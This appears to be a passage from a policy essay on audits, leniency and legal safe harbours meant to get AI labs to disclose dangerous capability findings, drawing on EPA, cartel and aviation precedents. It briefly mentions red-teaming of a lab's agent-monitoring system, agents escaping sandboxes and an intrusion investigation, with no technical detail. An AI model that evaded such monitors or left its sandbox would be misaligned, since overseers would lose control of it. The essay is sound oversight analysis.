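*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another experiment by the same economists in Gujarat, in which the regulator inspected a random group of plants about twice as often as before. Average pollution barely changed. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they tended to pick those they suspected of extreme pollution. The extra visits went mostly to plants with smaller violations, which the regulator seldom punished. This is some reason to combine random audits of AI labs with audits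 prompted by suspicion, and to doubt that more audits help much when no penalty follows.

Gujarat's method doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney twice and expect similar numbers, whereas two honest teams may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But a second team can check whether the first one missed a log, misreported a token budget or left out a failed safeguard. The shortage of auditors is harder to solve, because few organisations can assess a frontier model and many of their staff know people at the labs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when developers pay them. It cites a proposal by evaluators for minimum conditions of independence, covering access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when an evaluator should stand aside.

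### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR avoided part of the problem seen in Gujarat, because it took no payment from Anthropic for its reviews in autumn 2026, although it accepted free tokens. But Anthropic still decided whether to invite METR and what to show it, and had some control over what METR could publish. The terms of the reviews varied a great deal within three months.

| Review in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text |
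|---|---|---|
| September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly Anthropic's answers and scores on 212 benchmarks, plus ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| October: misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Could veto or redact it, and did neither |
| November: AI's effect on research | The private risk report, internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact anything non-public |

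METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the September review, and signed off on the text after Anthropic had the chance to edit it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October work relatively lightweight and say that Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions.

The November review is the most informative because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the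 true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public version contained nothing false, but it resembles the misleading report in which every sentence is true, and an outsider could catch the problem only by reading the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

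Readers can't check much of this. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and an Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

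Anthropic's reason is believable, since a lab that learned how a rival had doubled its speed would probably copy the method. But a right to redact anything non-public lets the company remove embarrassing facts as well as dangerous ones, and readers can't tell which were removed. A government could read the full text without publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to subpoena the full text from Anthropic. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from the published assessment and Anthropic's safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

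These reviews probably overstate what audits would achieve at other labs, because Anthropic volunteered for them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic also volunteered other bad news in the same report, an eleven-month gap in a safety filter that the company had not noticed earlier. A lab hiding something worse would have more reason to keep METR out. METR also worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it could find results that Anthropic had left out but not abilities that Anthropic had failed to test for.

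### Assessors inside developers

*Embedded assessments* give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, usually in the developer's own offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites similar arrangements in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but its case rests largely on two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

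In the second trial, the investigators were limited even with inside access. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had too little time to go through all the material themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An auditor with a legal right to enter would face the same shortage of time.

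The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, in Anthropic's case as an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay continuously and see whatever the developer's own safety researchers can see. A developer that refuses a request should give the assessors a specific reason. Assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessors would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. With assessors always present, the developer also couldn't time its tests around a visit.

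Developers object that assessors would see valuable secrets, take up staff time and perhaps uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. Assessors who work beside the same people for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass them, or may hope for a job at the lab. Rotating assessors would help, but it would sacrifice some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

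If embedded assessors raised q from 20% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter a developer from hiding the $50 million finding would fall from $250 million to $100 million. That is still a hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Someone with the power to impose a penalty also has to learn of the finding. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board first, and to a government body only as the practice matures. Until assessors report to a government body, their discoveries will have little consequence for the developer unless they become public.

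From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law's safety requirements. The company being audited hires the auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment. Before the first audits begin, the state could improve on this by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a charge on all large developers, and having a second team recheck a random share of their work.

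The audit's scope is a separate weakness. An auditor who checks whether a developer has followed its published framework would notice missing risk ratings, which the Midas Project found without any access, but might never look for the log of a working attack. To find that log, the auditor needs the right to search the developer's internal records and must be told to look for unreported findings.

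## Charging less for self-reported findings

An auditor doesn't have to search for a finding that the developer has already reported. Regulators in many fields therefore charge companies less for offences they report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell worked out how much less to charge, using the same model that determines which reports a regulator should audit.

An offender that cares only about its average loss reports when the charge, r, is no more than the chance of discovery, q, times the penalty, F:

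r ≤ qF

Suppose 200 of 1,000 factories have illegally dumped waste. The fine is $1 million, and inspectors visit 100 factories at random. They catch about 20 of the dumpers, so dumping costs a factory $100,000 on average. Now the regulator offers to charge $100,000 to any factory that confesses, and all 200 accept. Dumping still costs $100,000, so no factory has a new reason to start or stop. But inspectors now need to visit only a tenth of the 800 factories that reported nothing, which saves 20 visits, and the regulator still collects $20 million. Owners who dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a known $100,000 instead of risking a $1 million fine.

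The discount here is 90%, and it should be larger when detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to someone who confesses before the police have any evidence and a small one to someone who confesses later. They observe that real discounts are often modest even when offenders have a good chance of escaping.

The inspections have to continue even though they no longer find anything. In the example, every factory that inspectors still visit is innocent. If a finance ministry cancels the visits as wasteful, q falls to zero and the confessions stop.

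Self-reporting saves few inspections when there are only a handful of frontier developers. Kaplow and Shavell point out that it saves little when officers are posted to watch everybody, since police at the roadside have to stay there even after one driver confesses. Assessors stationed inside every large lab would also have to stay after one lab reported a finding. Early reports also help people limit the damage, as with a toxic spill, and this benefit matters more for AI.

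### Why reporting a capability finding costs more

In the factory example, the dumper has already saved money by dumping and keeps the saving whether or not it confesses. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability hasn't committed an offence. The offence, if the law creates one, is hiding the finding, and a developer that reports gives up H, its gain from hiding. Under the reporting condition, the highest charge it will accept is therefore

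r = qF − H

Suppose H is $50 million and F is $600 million, the maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

| Chance of discovery | Average loss from hiding | Highest workable charge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $150 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $60 million | $10 million |
| 8% | $48 million | −$2 million |
| 5% | $30 million | −$20 million |

When q is 8%, the developer won't report even under a free amnesty, and the regulator would have to pay it $2 million to do so. Each additional percentage point of q raises the charge a developer will accept by $6 million. Leniency therefore works only when detection is likely enough, and a regulator that offers an amnesty instead of audits will get few reports of findings like this one.

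In the 1991 version of their paper, Kaplow and Shavell suggest that rewarding truthful reports could improve on just waiving the charge, though they add that this is contrary to practice. A reward would also make testing more attractive to developers. But a lab could train a model to be good at hacking and then collect a payment for each kind of attack it reports. Raising q from 8% to 8.4% would achieve as much as the $2 million payment, without that risk.

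Labs should pay nothing for prompt reports, rather than the highest workable charge, because a charge would discourage them from finding out what their models can do. In the earlier example of a pathogen test with a 30% chance of revealing a danger, a $10 million charge for reporting would raise the lab's average loss from testing from $10 million to $13 million. With confessed dumping, the regulator has to keep the charge close to qF because a low charge would make dumping cheaper.

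A charge can discourage delay. Suppose again that a developer can keep $30 million of its $50 million by waiting until after the launch to report. Suppose also that q is 10%, that there is no risk of discovery during the wait, and that the charge for a late report is $35 million.

| Developer's choice | Gain it keeps | Average charge or penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report promptly | $0 | $0 | $0 |
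| Report after launch | $30 million | $35 million | −$5 million |
| Hide for good | $50 million | $60 million | −$10 million |

If the late charge were below $30 million, a developer would do better to wait than to report promptly. If it were above $40 million, a developer that had already waited would do better never to report. The regulator has to find the range between these amounts without knowing H or q exactly. If q is 8%, a charge in that range doesn't help, because the developer does better by never reporting than by reporting promptly.

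Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why people fail to report even when the law offers a discount. The discount may be too small, people may underestimate the penalty or not realise they have broken a rule, and some know that they in particular are unlikely to be caught. The last reason is a problem for a regulator that sets the same charge for everyone. If the average chance of being caught, q, is 10%, a lab where only four employees know about a finding may put its own q at 5% and ignore the offer. Leniency will therefore tend to attract the labs that were most likely to be caught anyway.

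### Concealment and self-monitoring

Offenders can also lower q by spending money to avoid detection, which the economist Robert Innes examined in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (2001). Offenders who report have no need to do this, so self-reporting saves that money as well as the cost of inspections.

Suppose a developer can spend $5 million to conceal its findings by moving a sensitive test to a contractor and taking the results by telephone. This cuts q from 10% to 6%. Hiding then costs it an average of $36 million in penalties plus the $5 million, or $41 million. That is less than the $50 million it gains, so a free amnesty no longer gives it enough reason to report.

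In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen described a different way for a company to keep q low. A company that is liable for its employees' crimes has a reason to monitor them, but what it learns may also help prosecutors convict it. If that risk is great enough, the company stops monitoring. Arlen proposed basing the fine partly on how much monitoring the company did.

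*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reports that the brewer Coors had this problem in the 1990s. An expensive study of its own plant in Colorado found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state had not known about the emissions, and it sought more than $1 million in fines when Coors disclosed the study.

A discount for monitoring can backfire if it isn't tied to reporting. Say a lab's own monitoring leaves records that raise q from 5% to 10%. If labs that monitor have the $600 million penalty halved, their expected penalty stays at $30 million (10% of $300 million instead of 5% of $600 million), which isn't enough to deter a lab from hiding the $50 million finding. The discount should therefore go only to labs that both monitor themselves and report what they find.

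### What companies report under the Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered this kind of discount since 1995. Its Audit Policy divides a fine into two parts. One takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the company. According to Pfaff and colleagues, EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 21 days without being prompted, and corrected it within 60 days. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation by chance gets 75% off the gravity part. Repeated violations don't qualify, nor do those that have caused or may cause serious harm.

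By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 sites, and EPA called the policy a success. Pfaff and colleagues then read the case files from 1994 to 1999 and compared the self-reported violations with those EPA had found by its usual methods.

Paperwork violations, meaning failures to report, notify or keep records, made up 91.5% of self-reported violations under the policy, against 17% of those EPA found itself. In one batch of 600 violations that EPA publicised, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Discharging pollutants into water without permission was the most common violation among EPA's administrative cases but hardly appeared among the self-reports.

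Fines show the same pattern. Before any discount, the average fine was $5,674 for self-reported violations, $17,800 in administrative cases and $527,236 in civil court. A fine is only a rough measure of seriousness, but self-reported violations also had lower average fines than administrative cases under nearly every individual law.

Pfaff and colleagues offer an explanation that fits AI closely. A company that reports still has to give back what it saved by breaking the rule, much as a developer that reports gives up H. So it gains by reporting only if the gravity part's share of the fine is larger than the chance of never being caught. Suppose EPA catches one unreported violation in ten. A company with a missing form might face a $100,000 fine, of which $95,000 is gravity. Reporting would cost it the other $5,000, while staying silent would cost $10,000 on average, so it reports. A company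 that has put off buying a filter might face a $1 million fine, of which $600,000 is gravity. Reporting would cost it $400,000, while staying silent would cost $100,000 on average, so it doesn't report.

EPA's data gave only total fines, so the researchers couldn't test this directly. The exclusion of serious harm must also explain some of the pattern. An AI regulator that copied that exclusion would refuse leniency for the findings it most needs to hear about.

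At least some companies consciously weighed the cost of reporting against the chance of being caught. In EPA's survey of the policy's users, one admitted there was a "good chance we would not be caught" and said reporting might have been too expensive without a guaranteed reduction in the fine. The policy was only a guideline for officials, and critics complained that it contained no enforceable promise. A developer deciding whether to give up $50 million will probably want the reduction guaranteed by statute.

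Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether companies that report their own violations go on to behave better. Regulators seemed to think so, because they moved their enforcement effort away from self-reporters. On average they were right. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. But in an earlier version of the paper, Toffel and Short found fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution only at plants with clean past records, and no such improvement at plants with poor ones.

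Relaxing checks is riskier in an industry with so few companies. An environmental regulator loses little by relaxing its checks on one bad plant out of thousands, but an AI regulator that did the same for one lab might stop monitoring a fifth of frontier AI development. Labs will find it easy to report a late form or a missing risk rating, and regulators shouldn't audit them less for doing so. The evidence also conflicts on whether inspections make companies more likely to use the Audit Policy, so theory supports the link between detection and reporting better than these data do.

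### An amnesty for hidden chemical studies

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main American law on industrial chemicals, comes closer to a duty to report capability findings. Since 1977 it has required companies to report information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk, whether or not anyone has been hurt. A company that sees tumours in laboratory rats has to report them at once, even if the chemical is still in research and has never been sold.

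Around 1990, EPA found that some companies were not reporting such results because they had gone on to assess all the evidence and decided that the risk was small. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) insisted that companies should report serious effects without that further evaluation. AI developers could similarly justify not reporting a finding by arguing that their safeguards make it harmless.

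Companies also complained that the penalties discouraged them from going back through old files. They had a point. The maximum was $25,000 a day, so a study that had gone unreported for ten years could in theory cost a company about $91 million, which gave a company that found one a strong reason not to report it.

EPA responded with a one-time amnesty. Companies had three months to sign up and then had to search their files. Each company would pay $15,000 for every unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. A company that handed over 167 of the $6,000 studies reached the limit, so it had no financial reason to hold back the rest. EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out. Two months later, it made the offer more attractive by letting companies neither admit nor deny that each late study was a violation.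 The first version had required them to agree that it was.

According to EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, 123 companies took part in the amnesty, and about 10,500 of the 16,063 reports the agency received between 1977 and mid-2005 followed it. The agency doesn't break these down by seriousness, but they can't all have been trivial, because the law covers only substantial risks and many companies told EPA that after reporting under section 8(e) they had warned workers, changed labels or stopped production.

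But at least one important study was missing. In 1981, the chemical company DuPont had tested pregnant workers and found that PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon, passed from mother to fetus. DuPont joined the amnesty, under which it could have handed over the study for a penalty of at most $15,000. EPA learned of the data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents in a lawsuit over contaminated drinking water.

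The fine for reporting can't be why DuPont didn't report the study. The company argued that the study only confirmed what animal tests had already shown, and it may have believed that. It also stood to lose much more than a fine, because the amnesty settled only EPA's claims under section 8(e) and didn't protect it from private lawsuits. In terms of the reporting condition, EPA had cut r almost to zero but left H unchanged.

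EPA's memo on the settlement also shows how far F can fall below the legal maximum. For the 1981 study alone, daily fines over nearly twenty years could have reached $183.8 million. If a judge had decided that the missing data hadn't directly disrupted EPA's work, the agency's penalty policy would have reduced that to $6.1 million. If the judge had counted only the last five years, the maximum would have been $16.6 million. In December 2005, EPA announced that DuPont would pay $10.25 million to settle this and other allegations, along with $6.25 million for environmental projects. It was the largest civil administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained.

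The amnesty had even weakened part of EPA's case. EPA alleged that DuPont had also hidden measurements of PFOA in people's tap water. DuPont claimed that EPA had waived enforcement for this kind of contamination, and the agency had amended the amnesty so often that the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of it. EPA feared it might recover nothing. The amnesty also didn't end the problem, since three of the other studies in the settlement were rat tests from 1997, a year after DuPont had settled under the amnesty.

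A new AI law could use a similar amnesty in its first months, because labs may already hold undisclosed findings. The amnesty should be short, final and offered only once, since a lab that expects another will wait for it. The regulator also needs enough staff to read reports promptly, because a warning about a model's hacking ability would be of little use after a long wait. During the first Trump administration, EPA described working through a queue of more than 3,000 section 8(e) reports and referring more than 900 of them to other parts of the agency.

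### Cartels and the race to confess

Leniency has exposed much more serious offences in competition law. Unlike a lone polluter, a company that secretly fixes prices with others can be betrayed by them. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has automatically granted immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses before an investigation begins. The other companies can still face fines and their executives can face prison, so a member that fears betrayal has a reason to confess first.

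Leniency's effect on cartels is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), by Nathan Miller, instead examines the timing of American cartel cases over twenty years. If leniency helps the authorities detect cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below the old level because there are fewer to find. The cases followed that pattern. Miller estimated that leniency reduced the formation of new cartels by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%, although those figures depend on his model's assumptions about how cartels behave.

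*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with more mixed results. Volunteers played competing sellers who could agree on prices and report each other. Fines alone reduced the number of cartels, but prices rose in those that formed, partly because players used reports to punish partners who had cheated. Leniency reduced the number further and made the surviving cartels more stable. When the experimenters paid players for reporting, players reported cartels systematically and prices fell. This last result gives some support to a negative r, at least where several people share the secret.

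A capability finding usually belongs to one company, so the race to confess doesn't carry over directly. But labs train similar models at about the same time, so one lab's report can lead the regulator to what another has hidden. Suppose a developer estimates q, the chance that a finding it hides will be exposed, at 8% before considering its rivals. It also sees a 30% chance that a rival will report the same ability, after which the regulator would test every lab's model and have a 50% chance of exposing the hidden finding. That raises q to about 22% and the highest workable charge from −$2 million to about $81 million.

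The regulator can strengthen this effect by announcing that a report from one lab will lead to tests of all the others. It shouldn't copy the rule that only the first to confess gets full leniency, because it needs to know about each lab's model. It could instead give the other labs a short deadline, say two weeks, to report the same ability free of charge.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

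In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction for approaching the airport and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. It removes names before sharing them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can escape a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found to have committed another violation in the past five years.

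NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Most describe small slips, such as flying at the wrong altitude. The scheme is meant to collect these, because a hundred similar reports can reveal a confusing chart before it causes a fatal accident. Pilots also have little to gain from silence. Air traffic controllers may already have seen the mistake on radar, so q is high. An honest report doesn't delay a product or help a competitor, so H in the reporting condition is close to zero.

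That makes aviation a better model for near misses at AI labs than for the $50 million finding. An engineer who notices that an agent has left its sandbox is in much the same position as the pilot, and could report it to a body that has no power to punish. Hiding the names would be much harder than in aviation, because tens of thousands of airline pilots might have misread the same chart, but anyone in the industry would know which lab had reported agents escaping through a shared software store.

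## Protecting reports from lawsuits

A regulator can waive its own fines, but it can't stop victims from suing, so EPA's amnesty left DuPont open to private claims. Protecting a company from such lawsuits usually takes legislation. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbours for developers that take part in a reporting scheme, because companies are reluctant to disclose anything that adds to their legal exposure.

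### Why a report helps the people who sue

In a negligence case, victims can show much more easily that a company was careless if they can prove that it knew about the danger, and a report to a regulator is dated proof. Without it, they have to find the right test log among thousands. In most American states, evidence that a company knew of a danger and ignored it can also bring punitive damages on top of compensation. (Knowledge matters less under strict liability.)

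Developers' reports may become more useful to plaintiffs. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If victims can sue under that duty, a developer's own report will be an obvious way to show a breach.

In the running example, suppose that $30 million of the $50 million gain from hiding comes from launching on time and keeping customers, and the other $20 million comes from paying less in lawsuits. The lawsuit figure depends on whether the developer repairs the model. The model will do $60 million of harm on average without a repair, and a $15 million repair would cut that to $20 million. If the finding stays hidden, victims recover 15% of their losses on average, so the developer expects to pay them $9 million. That is less than the repair would cost, so the developer has no financial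 reason to make it.

If the developer reports, victims can use the report in court and recover 70%. The developer then expects to pay $42 million in damages without the repair, or $14 million with it. So it makes the repair and expects to pay $29 million for the repair and damages together, which is $20 million more than if it had stayed silent.

### Four protections

*Confidentiality* means the regulator keeps the report from journalists, customers and rivals. It protects the developer's sales more than it protects against lawsuits, because a court can still order the developer to hand over its own copy. California's SB 53, as published on the legal site CounselStack, already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

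A *bar on use in court* prevents victims from using the report as evidence. They can still win with test logs, emails or the testimony of engineers.

Under a *presumption of reasonable care*, the court assumes that a developer was careful unless victims produce evidence that it wasn't.

*Immunity* means that victims get no damages even if they prove carelessness, although most versions make an exception for reckless or deliberate harm.

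All four lower H. The table uses assumed figures. Confidentiality saves $8 million in sales, a bar on use in court cuts what victims recover from 70% to 50% of their losses, and a presumption cuts it to 30%. Only developers that report get the protection. Those that hide face a 10% chance of a $400 million penalty, an average of $40 million.

| Protection | H | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
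| None | $50 million | Hides |
| Bar on use in court | $46 million | Hides |
| Confidentiality | $42 million | Hides |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $39 million | Reports but doesn't repair |
| Confidentiality and a bar together | $38 million | Reports and repairs |
| Immunity only after a repair | $36 million | Reports and repairs |
| Unconditional immunity for reporting | $21 million | Reports but doesn't repair |

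Unconditional immunity is the easiest way to get the developer to report, since it escapes even the $9 million it would have paid by hiding. But the developer then saves nothing by making the $15 million repair, so the model still does $60 million of harm unless the regulator can order the repair or warn people in time. The repair prevents $40 million of harm, so it saves the developer money only if victims recover more than 37.5% of their losses (15 divided by 40). Under the presumption in the table, they recover less than that. A weaker presumption that let victims recover 40% would still give the developer a reason to make the repair, but H would then be $44 million and the developer would hide.

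Immunity that depends on a repair avoids this problem, but victims bear the remaining $20 million of harm. With confidentiality and a bar on using the report in court, victims would recover half of that amount. The regulator could also improve its audits instead of changing the law of damages. If q rose from 10% to 12.5%, the average penalty would be $50 million, and the developer would report without any protection.

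### Immunity for publishing documents

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in the U.S. Congress, would protect an AI developer from lawsuits over errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card (a technical description of the model, its tests and its limits) and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill would not protect developers from lawsuits over reckless or deliberate misconduct.

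The bill wouldn't help with the $50 million finding. It defines an error as a false or misleading output, or a failure to do something the product is claimed to do, and a model that writes a working attack at a user's request has done neither. Publication is also the wrong way to disclose the details of a dangerous ability.

However, one clause is worth copying. It gives a developer that discovers "a new and material failure mode" 30 days to update its documents. If the developer misses that deadline, it loses its immunity for later harm caused by the failure to update. Victims would still have to prove when the developer made the discovery, so the clause works only if someone can get the logs.

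The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have covered much worse harm. It would have protected developers from liability when a model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of property damage, through certain weapons or through crimes committed without meaningful human intervention. To qualify, a developer had to publish and follow a safety protocol, release a summary of its test results with the model, and not have caused the harm recklessly or deliberately. Because of the threshold, a developer that met these conditions could have been liable for negligently causing 99 serious injuries but not for causing 100.

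OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee in May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Developers get this kind of immunity for publishing documents, even if they don't report what they find. A developer that discovered a danger after release and kept quiet could still claim immunity unless victims proved recklessness. In the running example, lawsuits would then cost the developer nothing whether it reported or hid the danger, so H would fall to $30 million.

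But lawsuits also expose hidden findings, as the one against DuPont did. If judges dismiss cases before victims see any internal documents, q falls too. If it fell from 10% to 7%, the average penalty would be $28 million, and the developer would still hide its findings.

### How California's protection shrank

SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for near-total immunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a plan for the state attorney general to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. Anyone sued over a certified model, including companies that had only used it, could cite the certificate as a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The bodies needed a plan for getting developers to report the risks they detected, so developers would have received protection partly in exchange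 for information.

The committee objected that a company using a certified model would have a reason not to examine the model's dangers, since nobody could then show that the company had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. In April 2025, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care. This would have applied only to developers, and victims could have overcome it with contrary evidence.

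By July 2026 the bill had dropped that too, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The governor signed the bill in September. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit that follows the state's criteria is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

The final law is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California had argued for. They pointed out that courts already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. The law leaves victims' rights almost intact, but gives developers little new reason to disclose.

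### A federal bill that protects the report

In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran drafted another bill for the U.S. Congress, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Unlike the state laws on incidents, it would explicitly cover capability findings, including findings that an AI could seriously help someone attack important software or develop a biological weapon. A developer would have to report such a finding to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had one.

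Under the bill, nobody could get a report through freedom-of-information laws or use it as evidence against the developer that filed it. The ban on use as evidence also covers material that the developer created for the "sole purpose" of reporting. Victims could still ask for the test log, because the developer wrote it for its own use, and they could still win damages with information obtained independently of the report.

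The penalties are much heavier than California's. The maximum fine is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence. If q is 10% and the fine is the only penalty, it takes 250 days of silence for the total maximum fine to become large enough to deter the developer from hiding the $50 million finding. If the two protections lower H to $38 million, it takes 190 days. The Commerce secretary could impose less than the maximum, though.

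A more questionable clause bars any government from using the reported information "to regulate" the developer or take enforcement action against it. Agencies could still use the information to enforce the reporting duty or to prevent a risk to public safety. But it is unclear whether an order to postpone a launch would count as regulating the developer or as preventing a risk. If it counts as regulation, the government could learn of a danger and be unable to stop the release.

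Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have instead proposed making licensed auditors immune from claims over models they had audited, while leaving victims' ordinary common-law claims in place (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). Their later FRONTIER Act would also create a confidential channel for incident reports and exempt audit assessments from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Victims could sue an auditor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

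Immunity for auditors may be necessary, because one large claim could bankrupt a small evaluation group, but it removes a penalty for careless work. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly makes up for this through licensing. An auditor can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems in writing.

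None of this was close to becoming law that autumn. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

GovAI lists its pilot of safe harbours separately from its proposal for compulsory repair plans. Combining the two would give labs that made a repair something like the table's immunity after a repair, or a milder protection. A pilot could start with near misses, where few victims would lose a claim. The regulator couldn't judge the pilot by the number of reports alone, because labs might file more trivial ones. It would also need to check whether auditors later found serious items that labs had left out.

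### What happened under three older laws

In 1998, Congress faced a similar problem with the Year 2000 bug, which made some computers misread the new century's dates. Companies were reluctant to say whether their systems would work, because customers could sue over the answer. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act let them label a statement as a readiness disclosure, which other parties generally couldn't use in a civil lawsuit to prove that what it said was true. A company was liable for a false statement only if it knew the statement was false, meant to deceive or was reckless. The protection covered statements made between July 1998 and July 2001.

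It is hard to tell how much the Act increased sharing. The deadline was approaching anyway, customers were demanding answers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had told public companies that summer to disclose more about their preparations. The Act does show that Congress can protect statements about a faulty product without blocking lawsuits over the product itself. Customers whose systems failed could still sue using other evidence.

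The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a closer model for a scheme covering AI labs. Hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't order hospitals to disclose these analyses or admit the analyses as evidence. The protection doesn't cover patients' original medical records. In 2019, the US health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals in the Medicare programme worked with such an organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. That is respectable participation for a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't show how many hospitals would have shared their analyses without the Act.

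In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that the Act didn't protect incident reports that state law required a hospital to keep. An AI law that requires reports therefore has to state that it protects them.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, called threat indicators, with the government or each other. It also exempts the shared information from freedom-of-information laws. But these protections didn't guarantee sharing. They stayed the same between 2020 and 2022, yet the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% in that period, partly because an important participant stopped contributing.

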